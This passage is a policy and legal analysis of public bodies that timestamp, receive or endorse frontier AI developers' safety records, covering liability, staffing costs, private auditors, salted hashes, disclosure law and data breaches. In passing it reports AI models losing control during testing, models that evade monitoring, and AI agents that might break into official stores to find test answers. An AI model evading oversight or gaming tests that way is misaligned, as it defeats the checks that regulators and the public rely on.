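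CAISI could reply that its decision not to pay for a backup server was a matter of policy. That defense would be weaker if its own manual required a backup and nobody had switched it on. The company would also need a state law that allows damages for purely financial loss. The Eleventh Circuit observed that Texas and the District of Columbia generally don't allow such damages for negligence unless the parties have a special relationship. Signing up for the service might create that relationship.

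Section 818.8 would be of little use to Cal OES for the same reason. In England, the company would rely on whatever AISI had promised about the service. In the EU, a dispute is more likely to be about a fine. A company that the Commission fined for filing late could challenge the fine by proving that the Commission's portal had been down, and would not need to claim damages.

The body can prevent most of these claims by stating in its terms that a company without a signed receipt within an hour should send the checkpoint to another witness. A company that ignored this instruction would have trouble blaming the body for its loss. The body should also publish the times of its outages, so that a gap in the signatures doesn't count against an honest developer.

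The third failure is the most damaging. A thief copies the body's signing key on 15 March and signs a false checkpoint dated 3 March. An investor buys shares because the checkpoint appears to clear the company of backdating, and loses money when the fraud comes out. The investor relied on a false statement, but the thief made it, and the body's fault was to guard its key badly. An American court could treat this as misrepresentation, because the loss came from trusting a signature, or as a separate failure of care, as in *Block v. Neal*. No obvious precedent settles which treatment applies.

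Liability might depend on whether the conduct involved discretion. How much to spend on security is arguably a policy choice, but keeping a signing key on a laptop is not if a written rule requires secure hardware. English courts are reluctant to hold a defendant liable for a stranger's crime, though they sometimes do when the defendant created the danger that the criminal exploited.

A single theft could also bring claims from many honest developers, whose genuine signatures nobody could trust any more.

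### eIDAS providers and the breast-implant certifier

Commercial timestamping companies in the EU accept more liability than most of these bodies would. Article 13 of the eIDAS Regulation makes a trust service provider liable for damage it causes, intentionally or negligently, by breaking its obligations under the regulation. A claimant has to prove that an ordinary provider was at fault, but the law presumes that a qualified provider was at fault unless the provider proves otherwise. If a key were stolen, for example, a qualified provider would have to show that it had guarded the key properly.

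Qualified providers bear this liability in return for the presumption that their timestamps are accurate. They must also have enough money or insurance to cover claims. They can limit their liability by telling customers in advance how far they may rely on the service, as long as third parties can also recognise the limits. A public body that bought qualified timestamps, as BOIP does, would leave much of this risk with the seller.

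The closest European case about a false endorsement concerns breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with industrial silicone, which is cheaper than medical silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system under EU law. TÜV's inspectors announced their visits and did not examine the business records that might have revealed the silicone purchases. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV for €40,000.

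In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device may break the rules must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also said that the certification system exists to protect patients, but it left the conditions for claiming damages to national law. Germany's federal court then rejected Schmitt's claim, while French courts have held TÜV liable to other women.

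*Schmitt* concerned medical device law and does not bind a body that signs AI safety records. Its reasoning suggests, however, that a court might let an endorser rely on a developer's documents until the endorser saw a reason for doubt, and then require it to investigate. A hash-only witness would see very few such reasons, but a failed consistency proof would be one. A body that runs an automatic server should therefore decide in advance who reads the error log and whom that person tells. Otherwise it could collect good evidence of tampering and leave it unread, much as the Boston office did with the first complaint about Madoff.

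### Testimony and borrowed approval

A body that signs or receives records can face high legal costs even if it wins every lawsuit. The BCCI depositors abandoned their claim against the Bank of England in 2005, after a trial that began in January 2004 and included a 119-day opening speech by one barrister. The Bank's immunity from negligence claims did not prevent the trial, because the depositors alleged bad faith.

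More often, a body would be a witness in someone else's case. If it only dates hashes, it can usually send a certified copy of its log or let the parties check its signature themselves. If it has endorsed a record, lawyers would want the officials who ran the tests to explain their methods, their emails and any disagreement among colleagues. AISI has few people who can run those tests, and preparing for court would take them away from testing.

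Agencies have some control over whether their staff give evidence about a record. US departments, including Commerce, have rules that stop employees from testifying about official business in other people's lawsuits without permission. EU officials also need permission to disclose what they learned through their duties. But if an agency refused permission too often, people would hesitate to rely on its signatures, because its staff could rarely explain them.

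Developers may also present a signature as approval, regardless of its wording. The sellers of the Neustadts' house told them about the FHA's appraisal during negotiations. Madoff's investors said they had relied on the SEC's "implied stamp of approval", although the agency had never endorsed his fund. A developer's sales team could similarly use the words "countersigned by the UK AI Security Institute" to suggest approval.

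American securities law makes it a crime to tell a buyer that the SEC's registration of a share offering means the agency has approved it, and requires prospectuses to say so. A law on AI safety records could apply the same rules to countersignatures. Until then, a regulator or institute could make developers promise not to advertise its signature. It could also publish a correction when they break that promise, and stop signing for those that keep breaking it.

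### What a disclaimer or an immunity would cure

The FHA's form for the Neustadts included a disclaimer that the appraised value "does not establish sales price". The couple relied on the appraisal anyway, and the trial judge awarded them damages. The government escaped liability only because of the statutory exception. In Neal's case, a regulation exempted the agency from liability under the construction contract, but that did not bar her claim of careless supervision.

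A disclaimer can matter more in England, where it helps to show that a body never accepted responsibility for a statement. But the House of Lords rejected a council's disclaimer as unreasonable in *Harris v Wyre Forest District Council* (1989), which resembles *Neustadt*. A couple had bought a house with a loan from the council after its surveyor valued the house carelessly, and they won their case despite the disclaimer. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 applies this reasonableness test to government departments as well as companies. A judge would probably be less protective of an AI developer or a large investor than of a family buying a modest house.

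For a hash-only countersignature, the disclaimer should be part of the signed text, because people can easily copy a signature without the notice on a website. It could read, "We checked the time and the continuity of this log. We have not read or assessed its contents." Anyone who quoted the signature as proof of safety would then have to omit the sentence next to it. A disclaimer is less useful for an endorsement, since a body can't easily say that a model is safe and also tell people not to rely on that statement. It also wouldn't have much effect on the claim of an injured patient who never saw the signature.

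A statutory immunity could fill those gaps and also cover outages. The Banking Act's protection for the Bank of England is a workable model because it excluded acts in bad faith. Congress, Parliament and the California legislature could each pass a similar immunity for their own bodies. For the AI Office, ordinary EU legislation cannot remove the right to compensation, because Article 340 is part of a treaty, but it can define narrowly what the AI Office promises to do.

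Full immunity would also remove a reason for the body to take care, which matters most in protecting its signing key. A sensible law would shield the body from liability for accidental outages and for receipts and countersignatures issued in good faith, but would leave it liable for breaking its own published rules on protecting the key. Existing law could continue to cover endorsements.

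## Staff, money and technical capacity

Legal protection is little use to a public body that can't do the work. A server can countersign checkpoints from every large developer at little cost. But before a body can responsibly endorse a record, someone has to read it and check the evidence, and few people are qualified to do that.

### The work behind each act

To sign hashes, a body needs a device that stops thieves from copying its key, an accurate clock and a second server in case the first fails. It also needs someone to install updates and investigate failed checks. All this costs about the same whether the body signs a hundred checkpoints a year or a hundred thousand.

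Night staffing could cost more than the equipment. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,600 of them after holidays, training and sick leave, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes five or six employees. A regulator or institute can avoid night staffing by telling developers to try another witness if no receipt arrives. Cal OES has an advantage because it already runs an emergency warning centre day and night.

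Cal OES has also had trouble with a large technology project, the replacement of California's 911 telephone network. When it first requested money for the project in the 2018–19 budget, it expected to finish by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) puts spending since 2019 at $456.6 million and the new completion date at 2030. Cal OES paused the project in late 2024 after reports that the first 23 call centres to start switching had suffered outages and lost or misrouted calls.

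A signing server is a much smaller project than the 911 system, and the software already exists. Cal OES blamed much of the 911 project's trouble on having four suppliers, which made faults hard to resolve. Its new plan relies on one statewide supplier, whose failure could affect every call centre. Threshold cosigning involves the same trade-off, since each extra witness provides backup but adds another system to check when something goes wrong.

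Receiving documents takes a little more work. Staff have to confirm who sent a file, check that it opens, back it up and control who can see it. At 15 minutes per document, a thousand documents would take 250 hours, or about two months of one person's time.

Endorsement is much slower, because experts have to examine the underlying tests. Software can help with parts of this, but the regulator or institute is responsible for the judgement.

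### A worked estimate

The figures below are an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose ten developers each send a checkpoint every hour. The number of signatures in a year is

$$10 \times 24 \times 365 = 87{,}600$$

or one every six minutes. If each took a hundredth of a second of computing time, the whole year's signing would take less than 15 minutes.

Now suppose the same developers each send four risk summaries a year, as large developers do under SB 53 unless they choose another schedule. That makes only 40 documents. If each needs *h* hours of review and an employee works 1,600 hours a year, the number of staff required is

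$$\frac{40h}{1600} = \frac{h}{40}$$

| What the reviewer does | Hours per document | Hours per year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the summary is complete | 2 | 80 | 0.05 |
| Compares it with earlier filings | 8 | 320 | 0.2 |
| Questions the developer and examines the underlying results | 80 | 3,200 | 2 |
| Repeats some of the tests | 400 | 16,000 | 10 |
| Tests the model independently | 1,600 | 64,000 | 40 |

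Cal OES has requested two positions for its SB 53 work. If those two people did nothing but review documents, they could spend at most 80 hours on each one. They will have less time than that, because Cal OES must also run the portal and review incident reports. Even with more staff, Cal OES couldn't do the work in the lower rows of the table, because SB 53 doesn't let it demand the underlying results.

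Incident reports could take up the same hours. California is considering whether to require developers to report every loss of control, and according to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI alone has acknowledged more than 80 during testing. If each of the ten developers reported 80 a year, Cal OES would receive 800. At four hours each, the reports would take 3,200 hours, which would occupy both employees full time, not counting any corrections developers sent.

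Annual averages also don't show the effect of deadlines. If ten summaries arrive on 31 March and each needs 80 hours, two people working 40-hour weeks will need ten weeks to finish them. A warning in the last summary could go unread until June. Endorsing a record before a release is even harder. In the 3 March example, the company's judgement comes only a week before the release, so a 400-hour review would need ten experts working full time.

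### Staff and budgets

The two California agencies that handle SB 53 are large, but their size is little indication of how many people work on AI. In March, the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee listed these proposals from the governor for the 2026–27 financial year.

| Agency | What the figures cover | Positions | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Whole agency | 1,914 | $3 billion |
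| Cal OES | SB 53 only | 2 | $618,000 a year |
| California Department of Justice | Whole agency | 6,093 | $1.3 billion |
| California Department of Justice | SB 53 only | 8 | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year |

The Attorney General's Department of Justice would therefore receive $4.3 million for SB 53 over the first two years. The California Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved both agencies' SB 53 requests in full.

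The Department of Justice would have four times as many people for SB 53 as Cal OES, possibly because of late changes to the bill. In the California Legislature's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the department estimated that it needed eight staff, including lawyers, analysts and IT specialists, partly to set up the reporting system and review incident reports. The final law gave those two tasks to Cal OES, but the department still asked for eight positions, so California may have more staff to penalize false filings than to detect them.

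The two Cal OES employees may get some help from colleagues at the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which Cal OES oversees. The California Department of Technology directs developers to send their incident reports and risk summaries there. The center's staff should understand a report about hacking, but a summary about biological weapons, or about a model that evades monitoring, would require different expertise.

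The other three bodies have more specialists. In 2025 the European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. That figure covers the whole office, including its safety unit and its work promoting European AI research and industry. AISI as a whole had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025. CAISI has had far less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year.

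On these figures, AISI is best placed to endorse records. Reviewing 40 documents at 400 hours each would occupy about a tenth of its technical staff, who would have to do less of the testing that makes AISI's opinion worth having. Any of the four bodies has the resources to sign hashes.

### When reports outrun readers

The US National Vulnerability Database, a list of known software security flaws, shows what can happen when a public body receives more than it can analyse. NIST, the agency that also houses CAISI, runs the database and adds information to each entry, such as the flaw's severity and the products it affects. Security teams use this information to decide what to fix first.

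In February 2024, NIST sharply cut back this analysis. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 12,720 new entries between 12 February and late May, and found that NIST had not analysed 11,885 (93%) of them. NIST hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September, but missed that target.

In March 2025, NIST reported that it was again analysing entries at roughly its old rate. But submissions had risen by 32% in 2024, so the backlog was still growing. A body that can handle 100 reports a month but receives 132 would leave about a quarter of the new ones unread and never reach the old ones. In April 2025, NIST gave up on part of the backlog by marking unfinished entries from before 2018 as deferred.

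New entries kept appearing in the database, each with an identifier and a publication date. The slowdown mainly affected the analysis. A body that issues receipts for safety records could likewise fall months behind in reading them and still prove when each one arrived. If it had promised endorsements instead, it would have nothing to offer until it caught up.

Banks' reports of suspicious transactions are a much larger example. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year, or more than 12,000 a day. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them that had filed more than 640,000 reports in total for 2017. Law enforcement had followed up on about 4% of the reports from the median bank.

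The institute wants lighter reporting rules, and its figure understates how much the reports are used, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72% had used reports filed under the same anti-money-laundering law between 2015 and 2018. Both figures can be right, because most investigators can find the database useful even if they ignore most of the reports in it.

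Safety records could be useful even if nobody reads them when they arrive. For example, the receipt for a record filed on 3 March could settle a dispute in September. Incident reports need to be read promptly, because a warning about a dangerous model loses much of its value if officials find it only after someone is hurt.

Banks also have a reason to report too much, because a regulator can punish them for missing a suspicious payment, while a needless report costs them very little. If California widened its definition of a reportable incident and kept penalties of up to $1 million, developers' lawyers would probably recommend reporting every doubtful case. Ten developers would not file millions of reports, but even a few hundred reports could overwhelm two people.

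One answer is to read fewer documents properly. Cal OES could choose ten of the 40 summaries each year by lot, after they arrive, and spend 160 hours on each. That would take one full-time employee. If each summary had a one-in-four chance of selection, a developer that filed a false one every quarter would avoid a close reading for the whole year with a probability of

$$0.75^4 \approx 0.32$$

An office could also have an AI model read every filing first and flag contradictions. But the most capable models come from the same companies that submit the filings, so officials would still need to read some of the unflagged documents themselves.

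### Leaving the reading to private auditors

Another option is for private auditors to read the records while the state decides which auditors are qualified. The two auditing laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 take this approach. SB 813 deals with "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

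SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for these organisations. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider their technical staff, methods and conflicts of interest. The agency must also work out when to suspend an organisation, such as for misrepresentations in its reports or lapses in cybersecurity. Each organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and funding, but the first is due no sooner than 12 months after the agency designates the organisation. If the agency took until the deadline to set the criteria, the first annual reports would arrive in 2029.

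*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". So a developer in California that expects a bad audit can decline one, though Illinois may require the same company to be audited.

The law does give developers a legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, an auditor's examination of it under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. Under an earlier draft, according to a summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, and the person suing would have had to prove otherwise. That would have given developers a stronger reason to seek an audit, but also to choose a lenient auditor.

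The state does not endorse the auditors' conclusions, and the Government Operations Agency must publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. This spares the agency most of the work of endorsement, but it still needs staff to supervise auditors. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the agency estimated that running the auditors' register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That is eight to 16 times what Cal OES requested for SB 53.

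Cal OES's request works out at $309,000 per position, including costs other than pay. At that rate, $5 million would fund about 16 people, who together could spend 640 hours on each of the 40 summaries. The comparison is rough, because the estimate concerned an earlier version of AB 1405 and the register covers far more than the largest developers. The state might also struggle to hire 16 suitable experts, since AI companies can pay them much more. Still, the cost of accrediting auditors is not negligible.

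### Auditors that developers choose and pay

Under SB 813, a verification organisation must be free of the control of the company it assesses. It may accept payment from that company at "reasonable market rates", as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while auditing it, and from taking on an audit if a financial or personal connection would be likely to impair their independence. The state can investigate violations and remove an auditor from the register, according to a summary published by CalMatters before the bill became law.

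These rules prohibit the most blatant deals, but the company still chooses its auditor and can choose another next year. The hope of repeat business is the "soft pressure" that Rif Saurous of METR described to California senators. This pressure would be unusually strong here because there are so few large developers. An auditor with ten clients paying equal fees could lose a tenth of its income by offending one of them.

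An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid matters a great deal. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial that the researchers ran with the state regulator, involving 473 factories. Some continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements.

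Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Those in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payment method alone. Chimney emissions are also easier to recheck than judgements about AI risk. The trial is still strong evidence against letting companies pick their auditors when the state could assign them.

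Developers accept part of this argument. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a proposal from Anthropic for compulsory outside evaluation. The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer, would see its unredacted risk report and would publish a review that included any disagreements. The right to publish would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result. But an evaluator that owns no shares in the developer may still want to be hired again, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

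California could copy the Gujarat arrangement by charging developers a fixed fee and assigning auditors from the register, as the state's November report suggested officials might do. Ten developers paying $61,800 each would cover Cal OES's entire SB 53 request. The auditors would cost far more, but the state would not have to pay for them from general taxes.

Officials would also need enough skill to catch a bad audit. If auditors completed 40 audits a year and officials repeated four of them at 400 hours each, the repeat audits would occupy one full-time expert. Each auditor should file a hash of its report before officials announce which four audits they have chosen.

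## Confidentiality, disclosure laws and breaches

Officials who read a developer's records closely enough to endorse them must also keep those records from leaking. A body that signs only hashes of the records has much less confidential information to protect, but it still has some.

### What a leaked record could reveal

If someone leaked the full file behind the 3 March record, a rival company would learn how an unreleased model performed and how its developer tests for danger. A hacker might learn which requests got past the safeguards, which would be useful until the company fixed the weaknesses. The file would also name the employee who judged the model safe, and that person might receive threats if the model later hurt someone.

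Some findings would be dangerous if they leaked. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information that developers could report to governments and other trusted recipients, including known vulnerabilities in the software used to build a model, the locations of data centres, and tests of whether a model can describe which biological agents are the most hazardous and accessible. If the record of such a test includes the model's answers, a leak would make those answers public.

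### Guessing a record from its hash

A body that holds only hashes has none of this material, but a hash hides only what nobody can guess. Suppose the company's record consists of the words "below threshold", and the company sends the body its hash. A dishonest clerk, or a thief who has copied the body's list, could read the record like this:

1. Write down the likely entries, "below threshold" and "above threshold".
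2. Calculate the hash of each.
3. See which one matches the hash on the list.

A capital letter or a full stop would change the hash, so the attacker might have to try a few hundred variations, which would take a computer a fraction of a second.

Longer records are safer only if they are unpredictable, and companies tend to use forms. Suppose each record gives one of 100 model versions, one of 31 dates, one of two results and one of 200 employees. The number of possible records is

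$$100 \times 31 \times 2 \times 200 = 1{,}240{,}000$$

A laptop trying a million possibilities per second would check them all in just over a second. If the form also has a score from 0.0 to 100.0, there are 1,001 times as many possibilities, and the search would take about 21 minutes.

A salted hash prevents this attack. Before hashing the record *r*, the company adds a long secret random number *s*, called the salt:

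$$h = H(s, r)$$

A 128-bit salt has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who suspected that the record read "below threshold" would still have to find the salt to confirm it. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every value would take about 10¹⁹ years.

In September the company reveals the record and the salt together, so anyone can recalculate the hash. The company can't pick a new salt that makes "above threshold" match the original hash, because it would have to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody has found such a pair.

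The company needs a new salt for every record. If it used one salt throughout, revealing it to prove the 3 March record would let people guess all the others. It also has to keep the salts safe, because it can't prove a record without its salt. A company that regretted a record could claim to have lost the salt, so a rule might require it to deposit its salts with a second body. Neither body could then guess the records on its own.

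Salts matter even if the company sends only checkpoints, because it may later prove that a particular entry is in the log. An inclusion proof for entry 3 contains the hash of entry 4. If entry 4 is an unsalted "above threshold", whoever receives the proof can work out its contents by hashing likely guesses. A checkpoint alone is harder to attack because it covers the whole log, and an attacker would have to guess every entry at once.

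### What timing reveals

Salting a hash hides the record's contents but not its existence. Suppose the company sends a hash whenever staff write a record, usually about five a day, and then sends 60 on a Sunday night. Anyone who sees the list will suspect an emergency. An investor could sell the company's shares, and an attacker could look for the weakness staff were trying to fix.

A single nightly checkpoint hides the hour of each record but still reveals how many there were, since witnesses need to know the size of the log. The company can disguise the number by adding dummy entries. If it adds enough to make 100 entries every day, an ordinary day has five real entries and 95 dummies, and the bad Sunday has 60 real entries and 40 dummies. Salted hashes of the two kinds look alike, but an investigator who opens the log can tell them apart because each dummy is labeled as one. The hash commits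 the company to that label, so it can't turn a dummy into a safety record later.

Irregular deposits are more likely than regular ones to reveal a planned release. If a company deposits a list of its safety records the day before each release, as AISI might ask, anyone who sees the deposit can infer that a launch is coming. A company that already sends nightly checkpoints of its log could avoid this by adding the list to the log.

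### California's exemption and its limits

Cal OES receives reports in readable form, and the California Public Records Act normally lets anyone request a state agency's files. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports, developers' reports on the risks of internal use, and reports from employees who raise concerns. The legislature says it exempted them because releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

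The exemption doesn't mention checkpoints. A checkpoint inside an incident report would presumably share the report's protection, but one that a company sent voluntarily each night might not. Other exemptions could still cover it, but the company would be safer if it used salts and a fixed schedule so that publishing the checkpoint would do no harm.

Under SB 53, Cal OES or the Attorney General may also send incident reports and employees' reports to the Governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the law doesn't require them to ask the developer first. The provision doesn't mention the summaries of internal-use risk. A federal investigator could therefore receive an incident report without the earlier summary in which the developer had called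 the risk of such an incident low.

Once a report reaches a federal agency, federal disclosure law governs the agency's copy.

### US freedom-of-information law

The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to request agency records. Its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information that they obtained from someone else and that is "privileged or confidential". For decades, courts generally treated information that companies had to submit as confidential only if releasing it was likely to cause them substantial competitive harm.

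The Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) ended the "substantial competitive harm" test. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments from 2005 to 2010. The department released the shops' names and addresses but withheld the sums. A trial judge ordered it to release the sums after finding that disclosure might cause some competitive harm, but not substantial harm. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

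The Supreme Court didn't decide whether information must be given under a government assurance of privacy to count as confidential. The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute* says an assurance can be express or implied, and that a notice on an agency's website can provide one. Under the department's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information*, private information stays confidential if the agency gave no indication whether it would publish it, but usually loses that status if the agency had indicated that it would.

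CAISI could therefore probably withhold the 3 March record if the company had kept it private and CAISI had promised confidentiality. CAISI would also have to show that the record was commercial information, and a test of a product seems likely to qualify. But if the company had published the score in a transparency report, CAISI could hardly call that score confidential.

CAISI's own list of arrival times is less protected, because Exemption 4 covers only information that an agency obtains from outside. A journalist might get the date a record arrived without getting the record itself. That would help the public check a developer's dates, but it also gives developers another reason not to let the timing of their submissions reveal an incident.

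Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold a record, and the U.S. Code's *Trade Secrets Act* can punish federal employees who reveal a company's trade secrets or operations without legal authority. They can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and must lose their jobs. Prosecutors have to prove that the employee knew official policy, a regulation or a law forbade the disclosure, according to the Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*. The Act doesn't cover Cal OES employees because they work for a state.

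### British and EU access rules

AISI is part of a government department, so the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Four of the Act's exemptions are the most relevant to developers' records.

| Exemption | What it covers | Must officials weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 23 | Information from or about security bodies such as GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | No |
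| Section 24 | Information that officials must withhold to safeguard national security | Yes |
| Section 41 | Information from an outsider, if the outsider could successfully sue over its release as a breach of confidence | No, but a court would consider the public interest in deciding whether such a claim could succeed |
| Section 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would be likely to harm commercial interests | Yes |

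Section 41 fits a record that a company gives AISI in confidence. It fits AISI's own test results less well, because AISI didn't obtain those from anyone else. To withhold its results, AISI would more often have to rely on section 24 or 43 and explain why secrecy serves the public better than disclosure.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information that it obtains under the Act. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

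The duty to delete makes it difficult for the AI Office to keep reports for long. If the Office deletes a Model Report after assessing it, it can't produce the report in a dispute four years later. The Office could argue that it still needs the file for as long as it can impose a fine. Keeping the report's hash and arrival time after deleting the text would be safer, because the Office could then check any copy the company later produced.

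Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU residents and companies registered in the EU a right to request the Commission's documents. The Commission can refuse if release would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. It must refuse if release would harm public security. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

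Developers therefore can't assume that a whole Model Report will stay secret. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected an appeal by PTC Therapeutics, a drug company that wanted the European Medicines Agency to withhold an entire clinical study report. The agency had planned to release the report with redactions, and the company had not shown how releasing particular passages would harm its interests. But EU courts let the Commission presume that merger and state-aid files are confidential, and the Commission could ask the courts to treat AI files the same way.

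### How a filing can waive legal privilege

American courts generally can't make a company reveal confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. The company can lose this protection, called attorney-client privilege, if it voluntarily shows the communications to someone else, including the government.

The Ninth Circuit's *In re Pacific Pictures Corp* (2012) arose from a long dispute over Superman. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer in a joint venture with the heirs of the character's creators, asked federal prosecutors to investigate the taking of documents from his offices. At his request, they subpoenaed the documents. According to the court, they also promised in a letter not to share them outside the government "except as may be required by law or court order". Toberoff handed the documents over, and D.C. Comics, which was suing him and the heirs, then demanded them.

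The Ninth Circuit rejected Toberoff's argument for selective waiver, which would let someone show privileged documents to the government and still withhold them from everyone else. Privilege exists to encourage frank conversations with lawyers, and a promise prosecutors make after a conversation can't have made it more frank. *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) explains that Toberoff's side had waived the privilege against all third parties, including D.C. Comics.

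Involuntary disclosure doesn't automatically waive privilege, but a subpoena alone doesn't make disclosure involuntary. Toberoff asked for the subpoena and didn't claim privilege, although it allowed him to redact privileged material. An AI developer that gives CAISI a lawyer's memo under a voluntary agreement would be in a similar position, even if CAISI promised to keep the memo confidential. SB 53 requires only reports and summaries, so a developer that attached legal advice to one would probably also be disclosing it voluntarily.

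The 3 March record is probably not privileged, because an engineer wrote it to decide whether to release a model, not to get legal advice. The risk is greater for incidents. A company might ask its lawyers whether a break-in meets SB 53's reporting threshold, and their memo might contain the most honest account of what went wrong. If sharing that memo with a regulator would also make it available to anyone who later sued, the lawyers will advise against sharing it. They may also take charge of the whole investigation so that more of its documents qualify for privilege. Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

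A company that keeps facts and legal advice in separate records could file the facts and withhold the advice. It could also lodge a salted hash of the memo containing the advice, to show that the memo existed by that date. This would probably not waive privilege, because a salted hash reveals nothing of the memo's contents, though no leading case seems to settle the point. If the company relied on the advice in court to show its good faith, it would generally have to disclose the advice.

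Congress could go further and copy for AI developers a rule it made for banks in 2006. A bank that gives privileged documents to a federal banking regulator keeps its privilege against everyone else. A similar rule would let AI regulators see developers' candid legal analysis without making it available to every opponent in court.

### Breaches of official stores

The banking rule that shields documents from lawyers does not protect them from hackers. In February 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, discovered that intruders had been reading its email. The table compares that breach with two earlier ones, at the SEC's filing system and at a federal website where chemical plants reported their security risks.

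| Official store | When intruders had access | When the public or those affected learned of it | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDGAR, the SEC's filing system | 2016 | September 2017 | Trading ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements, for at least $4.1 million in profit, according to the SEC |
| Chemical Security Assessment Tool | 23–26 January 2024 | Press reports in March 2024; notices to those affected in June | Possible access to data on more than 100,000 people, but no evidence of theft |
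| OCC email | Mid-2023 to February 2025 | First notice in February 2025; full seriousness disclosed in April | More than 150,000 emails from about 100 officials' accounts, according to Bloomberg |

The EDGAR hackers looked for test filings, which companies send to check that a submission will work. Some contained real, unannounced financial results. A body that receives safety records should therefore tell developers to use invented data in test submissions, and should secure its test system as carefully as the real one.

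The chemical tool held plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran it, said that it had encrypted the data and that the intruder's access would not have exposed the keys. Congress had let the programme's legal authority lapse six months before the break-in, but the files were still in the tool. A law that creates a store of safety records should also specify who deletes or returns them if the programme ends.

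The OCC breach lasted about 20 months and exposed sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY afterwards limited what they sent to the OCC electronically. Those banks have to answer to the OCC, but a developer that lost confidence in AISI could stop sending it records.

Business groups had already raised this danger in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) quotes a joint letter from CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which warned that without "ironclad safeguards" at Cal OES, the bill's transparency requirements could make people less safe. The groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, so they had an interest in stressing the risk, but the three breaches show that it is real. AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might also break into a store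 of developers' test methods to look for the answers to a test.

If the same hackers had broken into a body that kept only salted hashes, they would have found only the hashes and their arrival times. A body that needs to hold the records themselves can reduce the damage from a breach by storing them encrypted while an independent party, such as a law firm, holds the keys. A thief would then have to break into both organizations. This would also slow down officials, so it suits old test records better than urgent incident reports.

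### The case against secrecy

Confidentiality also protects a regulator that does its job badly. If Cal OES received a serious warning and ignored it, SB 53 would prevent the public from finding out through a records request. The SEC's inspector general investigated how the agency handled the Madoff complaints, but no independent investigator automatically examines Cal OES's files.

Late amendments to SB 53 reduced outside scrutiny of developers. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and instead gave Cal OES confidential summaries. They also removed independent audits that would have started in 2030.

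FOIA now favours companies that publish little, because information is more likely to qualify as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private. An AI developer that stopped publishing its safety scores could strengthen its argument for keeping future scores secret. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press were among the groups that filed briefs supporting the newspaper in *Argus Leader*.

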